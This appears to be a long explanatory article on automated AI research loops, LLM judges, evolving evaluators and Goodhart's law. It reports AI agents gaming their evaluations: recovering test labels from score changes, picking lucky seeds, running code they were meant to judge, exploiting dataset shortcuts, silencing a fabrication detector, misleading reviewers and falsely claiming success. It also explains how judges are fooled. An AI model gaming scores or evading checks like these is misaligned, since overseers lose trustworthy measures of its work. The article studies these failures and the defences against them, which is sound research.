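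The comparison favours the agents because they could invent methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents also put in more hours. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents were not obviously cheaper, either. In a follow-up from the same group, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 112 hours would cost about $17,000. The agents did achieve a much higher score in less calendar time.

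Some of the methods were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, relied on the fact that a preference between two replies shouldn't depend on which comes first. After some ordinary training, it tried random changes to the student's weights and moved towards those that made the student's preferences confident and the same in either order. This search is a small evolutionary loop inside the larger one, and its fitness function needs no labels.

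### Why the agents started in different directions

The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to change how much weight each training example gets. A second team of nine agents got no starting points and soon converged on a few ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, this team still reached almost three times the human baseline, but it improved more slowly than the first team and finished with a lower score.

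To measure the loss of variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the entropy of the mix. Nine agents working on nine different families have an entropy of 3.2 bits. If seven of them switch to self-training and the other two keep their original families, the entropy falls to 1.0 bits.

Copies of the same model that read the same forum will tend to choose the same research direction, so nine agents don't make nine independent attempts. Suppose each of nine directions independently has a 20% chance of containing a strong method, which any agent assigned to it would find. Nine agents spread across all nine directions will find at least one strong method 87% of the time, compared with 20% if they all work on the same direction.

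But the experiment compared only one team of each kind, and the follow-up found no such benefit. Chen and colleagues had teams of five agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Assigning the five agents different directions, each written by an experienced researcher, didn't help. Scores rose even though the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly.

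The two results may be compatible. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on published work. Convergence does little harm if the literature already contains a good answer. On the weak-to-strong problem, most published methods scored only about 0.2, so there was probably more to gain by looking beyond them.

### Four kinds of exploit

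The agents found shortcuts in the datasets. The data contained several proposed solutions to each maths problem, and one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. It could judge a solution by checking whether it gave that answer, without learning anything from the teacher. In the code task, the solutions came from several language models, and an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. The researchers had tried to prevent such shortcuts, for example by balancing correct and incorrect code at every difficulty level, but they hadn't balanced it for each model that wrote the code.

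They also selected lucky seeds, as in autoresearch, but with an extra step. In the extreme case, an agent trained many copies of the student with different random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. This passes some of the luck on, because the next generation learns from a model that the agent chose for its answers to those particular test questions. (The method that scored 0.93 is less exposed to this, since it combines the predictions of 16 seeds.)

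Some agents inferred test labels from changes in the score. An agent picked the five test questions it was least sure about, submitted both possible answers to each while leaving its other predictions unchanged, and kept the answer that gave the higher PGR.

On the code task, agents wrote tests for the code they were supposed to judge, ran them and used the results to answer whether the code worked. This is a clear case of omission because their answers were mostly right, but the designers wanted a way to learn from weak labels. The service received only predictions, with no information about how agents had produced them.

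The researchers had not predicted any of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries. An agent that runs the code it should be judging is easy to recognise, but choosing a lucky seed can look like an ordinary comparison between two runs, so the 0.97 may still partly reflect selection for luck.

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026), a digest of new research, calls the list of exploits a contribution in its own right. That seems fair, because a team designing a similar experiment could learn more from the list than from the winning methods, which depend heavily on the models and data used.

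### How a score reveals the labels

Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An agent submits a set of predictions, gets a score, then changes its answer to the first question and submits again. If the score rises, the new answer is correct, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the agent can learn all 1,000 labels in 1,001 submissions and get a perfect score without training anything.

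This is still visible after converting accuracy into PGR. With the 20-point gap from the earlier example, one correct answer adds 0.1 points of accuracy, or 0.005 of PGR, which shows up in any score with three decimal places.

Changing many answers at once can reveal labels faster. The number of correct answers ranges from 0 to 1,000, so one score can carry up to about 10 bits of information, while a yes-or-no label is 1 bit. No strategy can therefore be sure of recovering all 1,000 labels from fewer than about 100 scores, but a good one needs far fewer than 1,001. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, recovered all 512 hidden labels in a medical-imaging contest from 98 scores, and dropped from 4th place to 225th when the organisers used the full test set.

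Inferring five labels is a much smaller leak, although the design did not limit the number to five. On a test of 1,000 questions, five labels would add at most 0.025 to the PGR, far too little to explain the difference between 0.23 and 0.97.

A scoring service that returns less information leaks less. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested an extreme case in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using a stricter relative of the Ladder mechanism in which the agent learns only whether a submission is a new best. Their argument for why it works also relies on counting. Suppose an agent makes up to 50 submissions and stops at its seventh improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six improvements can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. If the training data and random numbers are fixed, each pattern of replies leads to one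 final model, so at most 14 million models could be the seventh improvement.

The chance that a fixed model's test accuracy is far from its true accuracy shrinks very quickly as the test grows. With 5,000 test examples and 14 million possible models, the winner's score will still be within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. If the agent saw its exact test accuracy each time, there would be about 10^185 possible sequences of scores, and the same formula would guarantee only that the winner's score is within about 21 points.

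These are worst-case limits, and actual agents did much better. In the one-bit runs on five classification tasks, the gap between validation and held-out accuracy was at most 1.9 points.

Agents may not need exact scores to make progress. Bertran and colleagues compared agents given one-bit feedback with agents given full scores on eight tasks, ranging from census data to language modelling. On every task, the agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well on held-out data. But the comparison used only three runs of each kind, on tasks where large improvements come from well-known techniques. Exact scores could matter more on an open research problem, where progress may come in small steps.

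### Limiting submissions and hiding the questions

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the exploits only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same exploits.

A limit on submissions reduces how much the service reveals about the labels, so it does little against an agent that gets its answers elsewhere. Running the code or choosing the most common answer takes only one submission. An agent can also try many seeds on its own data and submit only the most promising, or save its submissions for the questions where it is least certain.

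In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues had each agent submit a trained model, which a separate evaluator ran on test questions the agent never saw. The agents could no longer change one answer at a time or run the test code.

This wouldn't block every exploit from the earlier experiment. An agent could still run the code in the training data to label it correctly, then train the student on those labels instead of the teacher's. Catching this requires checking the method as well as the model. Chen and colleagues used a language model to read each method's code before training and reject methods that broke the rules. Each agent also had to write a short description of its method before seeing any results, and a second check compared the description with the code.

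They also made it harder to raise the score through narrow improvements. For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

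A review of all 1,601 methods flagged 39, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten built training data to imitate a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer, with some cases in more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its task. The reviewer was a language model and may have missed cases, so 2.4% is better treated as a minimum. Still, luck seems to have been the main exploit that worked under this design, and repeated runs on fresh seeds can address it.

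Bertran and colleagues suggest another check, in which a fresh agent rebuilds the winning method from a very short prompt, without access to the validation data. A prompt of 128 tokens has little room for leaked labels. They tried this on agents that they had given the validation examples and told to maximise validation performance at all costs. At 38 of 102 points in the runs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The rebuilt model fell clearly short of the original in all 38 cases, and in only 6 of the other 64. But the check would miss a shortcut such as "choose the most common answer", which fits easily into a short prompt.

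### Why the out-of-distribution test missed the shortcuts

Wen and colleagues expected some overfitting, so they included out-of-distribution questions, which come from a different source or difficulty level than the training data. The extra maths questions came from the AIME, an American competition, and the extra code questions were harder problems from the same collection as the training data. A method that had only memorised features of the training questions should have done badly on these.

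Several of the shortcuts passed anyway, probably because the new questions differed in difficulty, while the shortcuts depended on how the researchers had built the dataset. If a competition problem also comes with ten sampled solutions, and six of them give the answer 42, 42 is still a good guess. A language model that writes more reliable code than the others on easy problems will probably do so on harder ones too.

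To expose a shortcut, a test has to change whatever the shortcut relies on. For the maths task, designers could include only one solution per problem, or choose problems so that the most common answer is wrong half the time. For code, they could use solutions from language models that don't appear in the training data. However, designers can only do this for shortcuts they have thought of.

Testing a method on an entirely different task is less precise, but it doesn't require designers to guess which shortcut the method might use. For example, a method can't run code or pick the most common answer when the question is which of two chat replies people prefer. A method that works on chat, maths and code is therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of any one dataset.

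### How far the 0.97 carries over

The researchers applied two of the methods from the chat task to the maths and code tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

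These results are better evidence than the 0.97. The agents could submit without limit, so the chat test had become a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The search had not used the maths and code tasks, although adjusting the settings could have let luck affect those results too. It seems reasonable to conclude that the best method is a real improvement on the published ones, and that the size of the improvement depends a lot on the task. Only two methods were tested, so it is unknown how many of the others would transfer.

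A trial at production scale was less successful. The researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and preference data. Accuracy on the held-out evaluation rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the method did not help more because they asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way.

Anthropic's summary and full report differ on which method the trial used. The summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. That method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example and corrects the labels accordingly. If the full report is right, the disappointing trial shows little about the method that scored 0.97.

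### Replications and criticism

No independent team seems to have published a replication, although the code and datasets are public. The follow-up by Chen and colleagues studies a different problem, but its methods transferred better. On all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

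Its agents' best method also outscored the best human idea on each of the seven problems where researchers had proposed ideas, but the comparison was again unequal. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

Other experiments suggest that exploits like these aren't specific to Claude or to this problem. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which has agents train language models to do well on benchmarks, found that all its agents showed awareness of the rules against using test data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max still gamed one benchmark with three of the four models it was training. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two agents memorised the rows of data that determined its score. It stopped when the researchers added a paragraph to its instructions telling it that there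 was a held-out test. Adding a paragraph is much easier than building a new scoring service, though it would presumably not stop an agent from exploiting a shortcut that also works on the held-out data.

A clear score doesn't guarantee good research either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, so it's hard to say whether it or the weak-to-strong problem is more typical.

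The most general criticism comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of judgements that people make badly and can't easily check, such as whether a good result on an honesty test means that a more capable model will be safe. If agents learn to produce work that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers tend to miss. Copies of one model may also make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that a result is correct.

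This is mostly an objection to extending the method, and Anthropic accepts that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. The two sides disagree more about the implications. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need good research judgement if they can try enough varied ideas, and that the bottleneck will move from having ideas to designing evaluations. That is plausible where each idea gets a trustworthy score. Without one, someone still has to judge which ideas are good, and Anthropic has found that models do worse than human researchers on TASTE, a test concerned with safety research that lacks such scores.

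## Loops whose evaluator is a language model

An LLM judge is a language model that reads each candidate's output and returns a score. It lets a loop run unattended toward goals that no exact checker can verify, such as making a research paper original or a proof easy to follow. Experts often disagree about such qualities, so designers can't write a rule that settles them.

In direct rating, the judge scores one output on a scale, such as 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs, and the loop ranks candidates by their wins. A rubric splits the goal into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a paper compares its method with a baseline, and the score is the share of questions answered yes. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a loop that used failed rubric items to rewrite an agent's instructions for writing reviews. When a second model graded fresh reviews, the score still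 rose from 0.58 to 0.74, just below the 0.78 for expert-curated instructions.

A judge may score the same text differently each time, so many loops average several ratings. If single ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average of five independent ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.45. But if the judge gives every confidently written paper two extra points, the average for those papers will also be two points too high.

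### The AI Scientist's reviewer

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, proposes machine-learning ideas, runs the experiments and writes complete papers on the results. Language models also choose which experiments to continue. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) scored the finished papers with an automated reviewer. The reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews of each paper under the NeurIPS conference guidelines, then combine them into a decision to accept or reject.

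They compared the reviewer's decisions with the real ones at ICLR, another large conference. For a human baseline, they used an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of papers accepted by the conference that the reviewer also accepts and the share of papers rejected by the conference that it also rejects.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
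|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |

On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer is as accurate as the human committee, but it makes the opposite mistakes. This matters for a loop that searches through mostly weak papers. If 100 of 1,000 papers are good, the automated reviewer would accept 83 good ones and 468 bad ones, so 15% of its choices would be good. The human committee would accept 48 good ones and 153 bad ones, or 24% good. (The two conferences had different papers, so this comparison is rough, and a stricter threshold would probably make the automated reviewer's errors look more like the committee's.)

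An earlier comparison was also biased in the reviewer's favor. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.18 between scores from the reviewer's first version and the average human score, against 0.14 between two human reviewers. But an average is less noisy than a single review, so scores tend to correlate with it more strongly. If any two humans' scores correlate at 0.14, one human's scores would correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others.

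Even perfect agreement on these papers would not show that the reviewer is safe to use for selection. Selection would favour whatever the reviewer overrates, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector for fabricated tool use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested the use of judge scores in a loop on table recognition, where outputs can also be scored exactly. Judges that looked good in ordinary evaluation did not reliably improve the outputs when the loop acted on their scores.

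Yamada and colleagues used their automated reviewer mainly to compare versions of the system, and found that newer language models produced higher-scoring papers. The higher scores may reflect better papers, or just papers that are more convincing to a language model. Human reviewers provided better evidence, but they saw only three papers, which the researchers had selected by hand. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance at an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The team judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

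### How often judges are wrong

Judges tend to favour their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on tasks where a program could check every rubric item. For items that an output had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On coding tasks, the ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2 for ten of the judges, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio of 20 compares two small error rates. The bias was worst in pairwise comparison. A majority vote of five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

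Some judges also accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, submitted ten such answers to judges that had been given the correct answer. On one set of general questions, the most successful empty answer passed 80% of the time with Llama 3 70B, 29% with GPT-4o, and 3% to 4% with o1 and Claude 4. Majority voting did not reliably help, but training a judge on 20,000 extra examples of empty answers brought the acceptance rate close to zero.

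Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* that Llama 3.1 8B always chose a winner between two empty answers, and that its choice between equally good answers depended almost entirely on their order. Two other judges never preferred one of two identical answers in 102 trials. However, with strict instructions, one of those two picked the better of two different answers only 59% of the time, counting ties as misses, so a judge can pass a test for bias and still guide a search poorly.

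Judging agents is harder than judging short answers, because an agent can report success without doing the work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how well judges distinguish false reports of success from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best scores were about 0.65 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another. Judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

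A model may also be worse at finding its own errors than another model's. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), two leading models scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on the same scale when they looked for faulty code written by a small model, but they only weakly separated their own faulty code from their own working code. The comparison was exploratory and used different sets of programs, but it is a reason for caution when one model both writes and judges.

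### What happens when a loop optimises against a judge

These error rates are for outputs that nobody had selected for fooling the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of such selection. A small Qwen model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its own preferences. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the correct answers stayed at about 20%.

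The gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from two error rates:

```
gap = (1 - accuracy) × wrong answers accepted - accuracy × right answers rejected
```

The gap can't be larger than 1 − accuracy, because the judge can inflate the score only by accepting wrong answers. At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 80 points, and here it reached 74. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was 9 points. So the danger is greatest on problems that the candidates usually get wrong, which include most problems worth giving to a research loop.

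Using several judges didn't solve this. Zhou tried a panel of judges from three model families that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. Training used only one of the judges, but all three tended to accept plausible errors, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 44% before training to 55% afterwards.

Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. This is a strong result for problems with a single short answer, but it's hard to see how a judge could do the same for a research paper, where there is no answer to match.

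*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that found wording a judge favored, without any hint that such wording existed. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, which looked the same on the scoreboard as a real improvement.

### One epoch of the Red Queen Gödel Machine

If a loop will eventually exploit any fixed judge, one response is to keep improving the judge. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, first described in June 2026, improves its judges alongside the agents they score. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the pooled results of their descendants. Each entry in the Red Queen Gödel Machine's archive contains a working agent, such as a paper writer, an evaluator, such as a paper reviewer, and a third agent that edits the code of all three.

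Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, divide the search into epochs. An epoch for paper writing goes like this:

1. The loop freezes one reviewer, which will score every paper until the epoch ends.
2. The search edits and tests agents as usual. Its edits also produce new reviewers, called challengers.
3. The loop tests the challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels. For papers, the anchor is 100 real submissions, half accepted and half rejected.
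4. If a challenger beats the current reviewer on the anchor, it takes over. The loop then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from two reviewers aren't comparable.

To limit the effect of luck, the loop compares cautious estimates of each reviewer's accuracy instead of raw scores. Each estimate is the 5th percentile of the accuracies that are plausible given the reviewer's results. A challenger with five correct decisions out of five gets about 0.61, so it does not replace a reviewer with 40 out of 50, which gets about 0.69.

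The loop rescores old agents only when the search returns to them. Each checkpoint also comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, so replacing reviewers requires rescoring at most about twice as many results as the search produces. Scores from code tests stay in the archive throughout.

### Results on code, papers and proofs

The main baseline is the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator:

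| Task | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 held-out tasks |
| Polyglot (programming exercises) | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 held-out tasks |
| Paper writing, acceptance rate | 21.8% | 40.5% | 100 papers, four automated reviewers |
| Proof writing, mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems, three automated graders |
| Proof grading, agreement with people | 65.7% | 67.3% | 548 proofs |

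(The proof-grading row comes from a separate experiment with a different model. In the main experiment, the evolving grader reached the best accuracy at a third of the fixed search's cost.)

The coding gains amount to two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot. It is also doubtful that better judging caused the DeepSWE gain. Iacob and colleagues checked the code reviewers' decisions against the test results and found that every reviewer before the last had accepted between 82% and 100% of failing patches. The winning coder appeared after only three of the 11 replacements, so the reviewers that guided its search had accepted most failing patches. More likely, the coder and reviewer shared so much code that edits made for one also helped the other. About 83% of the accepted code changes affected both.

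The last reviewer was much stricter. It accepted 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of the patches that passed the tests.

The gain in paper writing is larger, and it appeared with all four reviewers on the panel, although their acceptance rates for the same baseline papers ranged from 1% to 64%. The lowest rate came from the AI Scientist's reviewer prompt. No person read the papers, so the result shows that the evolved writer is better at satisfying automated reviewers, including some that weren't used in its search, but it doesn't establish that it writes better papers.

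For proofs, the evolving system also competed with a human-engineered prover for Olympiad problems, which scored 4.07. The evolved prover scored higher, but one of the three graders had evolved alongside it. Without that grader, the two provers scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08. The human-engineered prover also earned full marks more often, on 55% of its grades compared with 48% for the evolved prover.

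The clearest evidence for replacing evaluators comes from a run that kept the same reviewer throughout. The reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its score could no longer distinguish one writer from another.

Replacing the reviewer didn't automatically correct its biases. The reviewer from the baseline search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted, and gave its successors credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI and human papers, but its accuracy on real submissions was 80%, compared with 88% for the baseline reviewer. Nobody had checked whether the collected papers were bad, so a reviewer could earn the credit by recognising AI writing and rejecting it regardless of quality. Equal acceptance rates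 are also a sensible target only if the AI and human papers are equally good.

### VeriEvolve

A language model can also write an evaluator instead of acting as one. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that use tools to reorganise files or update databases. The result of such a task is easy to inspect, but someone has to turn the instructions into checks. For MCPMark, the benchmark the paper uses, experts spent several hours on each task and its verifier.

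VeriEvolve first generates possible end states from the instructions, some correct and some subtly wrong. A language model then writes an evaluator, a program that must distinguish the correct states from the wrong ones. The loop freezes this evaluator and uses it to score changes to an agent's workflow. After the search, VeriEvolve revises any evaluator that accepted a wrong result.

On 30 file-management tasks, the evaluators agreed with the experts' verifiers on all 141 invented states. The same model family had written both the states and the evaluators, so this was a fairly easy test. On 122 different states that agents later produced, the evaluators agreed on 113, accepted three wrong results, and rejected six correct ones.

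These evaluators were still good enough to guide the search. A weaker agent using GLM-5.2 went from solving 6 tasks to 18, and a stronger one using Claude went from 27 to all 30. Li and colleagues did not run a control with the same number of attempts but no guidance from the evaluators, so some of the gain may come from repeated attempts.

The evaluators accepted 21 of the weaker agent's results, but three of those were wrong. In one task, the agent had to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in each of eight empty folders, but the evaluator checked only five of them. VeriEvolve compared the faulty result with a correct one from the stronger agent, generated new test cases from the differences, and added the missing folders to the check. It repaired the other two evaluators in the same way, and all three then rejected the results they had wrongly accepted.

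The repairs reduced the number of known false positives from three to zero. The error rate may still be above zero, because the repairs targeted those three results and too few other states from the same tasks remained for a fresh test. Under the repaired evaluators, the weaker agent solved one of the three tasks.

VeriEvolve still depends on the experts' verifiers, even though the models never see them. Li and colleagues used the verifiers to select evaluators that were accurate enough, identify the three false positives and confirm that the stronger agent's results were correct. They also considered flagging a result whenever the two agents' accepted answers differed. This would have caught all three errors but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results.

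### Does a better judge only move the problem?

One objection to evolving the judge is that something still has to evaluate it. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the anchor does this. If the anchor's labels are biased or leave out part of the goal, the loop will select reviewers with the same faults. For example, conference decisions are a noisy measure of a paper's quality, so a reviewer that predicted them perfectly would reproduce that noise. Iacob and colleagues accept that the anchor limits how good their evaluators can become.

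The judge has to score thousands of new outputs, but the anchor is only used to pick the best of a few dozen judges, so people can label a small set carefully instead of reviewing every candidate. The writers never receive a score from the anchor, so they can't exploit it directly.

The number of examples needed to choose a judge reliably depends partly on how many judges the loop compares. If 50 judges are each 80% accurate and make independent errors, the best of them will appear about 89% accurate on 100 examples and about 83% accurate on 1,000. When Hu and Tang started their loops from instructions that already worked well, gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on 16 questions disappeared on held-out data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes the same problem in the judge itself, where tuning on 10 examples fitted the judge to those examples rather than to human judgement in general.

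A large anchor can still fail if it doesn't resemble what the search produces. A reviewer might judge human papers from 2024 very well but misjudge a style that a writer evolved last week. Adding newly labelled outputs from the current search would address this, but people would have to keep labelling for as long as the loop runs. Even if the anchor ranks reviewers correctly, the loop can promote a bad one when all the candidates are bad. On DeepSWE, the only reviewer that could recognise failing patches scored highest on the anchor, but until it appeared, the loop kept promoting reviewers that couldn't. A minimum standard for promotion would have prevented this.

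Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, tried to do without trusted labels. Their evaluator uses tools to inspect what an agent has done, for example by reading the cells of a spreadsheet. Both the agent and the evaluator can change while they work on a task. A fixed language model compares the old and new evaluators' reports on the same outputs, and the new evaluator replaces the old one only if the model picks its report regardless of which report is shown first.

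The method raised the success rate on 600 office-automation tasks from 22.3% with a single attempt to 37.0%. A search that used the benchmark's real scores reached 42.6%, so the method achieved nearly three quarters of that gain without them. A version with a fixed evaluator reached 35.4%, so most of the method's gain didn't depend on evolving the evaluator. The 1.6-point difference between the two versions is smaller than the variation between runs.

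This counts against the view that every such loop needs a labelled anchor. But the evaluator could check facts, such as whether a file existed or a total was correct, without relying on the agent's claims. Those facts partly served as an anchor, and a judge of originality or clarity has no comparable facts to check. The runs also lasted only three rounds, which gave the agents little opportunity to find the evaluator's weaknesses.

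## Why selection separates the score from the goal

Judges, timers, simulators and test suites can work well on ordinary candidates and then fail once a loop uses their scores to select candidates. Goodhart's law is the general form of this problem: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

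In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four variants that describe how a search selects a bad candidate. Omission, defect and luck instead describe what was wrong with the score.

In regressional Goodhart, the score is the true value plus some error, so the top scorer tends to be a candidate whose error raised its score. The simulated hopper that scored 2,648 and then fell over is an example.

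In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the goal for ordinary candidates but not for extreme ones, and selection pushes candidates toward the extremes. Karl Sims's simulator was accurate for slow swimming, but evolution produced creatures that twitched too fast for it to simulate accurately.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated but the score doesn't cause the goal. Changing the score may then leave the goal unchanged, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains. For example, when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents fabricated tool use, a detector flagged it. One agent stopped the detector from registering the fabrications without fixing the underlying fault.

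In adversarial Goodhart, an agent games the score. Anthropic's automated researchers did this when they submitted both possible answers to a test question and kept whichever raised the score. The variants overlap, and the agent that silenced the detector could arguably count as adversarial too.

### Value plus error

As a simple example of the regressional variant, suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score among 1,000 candidates is therefore on average about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

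Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the winning score, and the winner's true value is about 2.3. That is much better than a random candidate, whose expected value is 0, but worse than the 3.24 that an error-free evaluator would have found.

When the two spreads differ, the variances determine the split:

```
expected value = score × value variance / (value variance + error variance)
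```

Late in a search, the remaining candidates are often similar, so evaluator error accounts for more of the difference between their scores, even if the evaluator is no noisier than before. If the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the error has a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates will score about 3.3 above the mean, but its true value will be only about 0.13 above the mean.

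*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In this model, the correction multiplies each score by the fraction in the formula. If every candidate has the same error variance, this corrects the estimate of the winner's true value but doesn't change which candidate wins. If error variances differ, it can change the winner. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, and candidate P scores 3.0 with an error variance of 2, while Q scores 2.4 with an error variance of 0.5. P's expected value is 3.0 × 1/3 = 1.0, and Q's is 2.4 × 2/3 = 1.6, so Q is the better choice.

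More search never does harm in this model. With equal variances, the winner's average true value rises from 1.8 with 100 candidates to 2.3 with 1,000 and 2.7 with 10,000. If a loop's results get worse as it searches longer, the cause must be something other than mild, independent noise.

### Rare, large errors

Extreme values are unusually rare when errors are normally distributed. The chance of an error above 10 standard deviations is about 1 in 10²³, so no search will ever encounter one. Heavy-tailed errors also have rare extreme values, but these are much more common than under a normal distribution, and this changes which candidates are selected.

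Suppose a candidate's score is its value plus an error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. A score of 10 is then roughly ten billion times more likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 than from an ordinary value and an error of 10. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³. An error above 10 is then only eight times rarer than an error above 5, while the chance of a value above 5 is still about 1 in 3.5 million. An ordinary value with an error of 10 is therefore hundreds of thousands of times more likely than the even split. As winning scores climb, the winner's expected value falls back towards 0, the average for all candidates, so the gain from selection disappears.

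*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of its error distribution. It distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. In the model above, over-optimising is at worst useless. It can be harmful if the candidates with the largest errors also tend to be bad ones, which breaks the model's assumption of independence. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version of the theory without that assumption.

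In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa and colleagues studied heavy-tailed errors in language model training. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They showed that this penalty doesn't solve the problem, because a model can sometimes get a very high score by changing its behaviour only slightly, without becoming more useful.

An evaluator defect has much the same effect, because the points it adds have little to do with how good the candidate is. Suppose an evaluator measures true value perfectly, except that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug and scores 10. These candidates do no real work, so their true value is 0.

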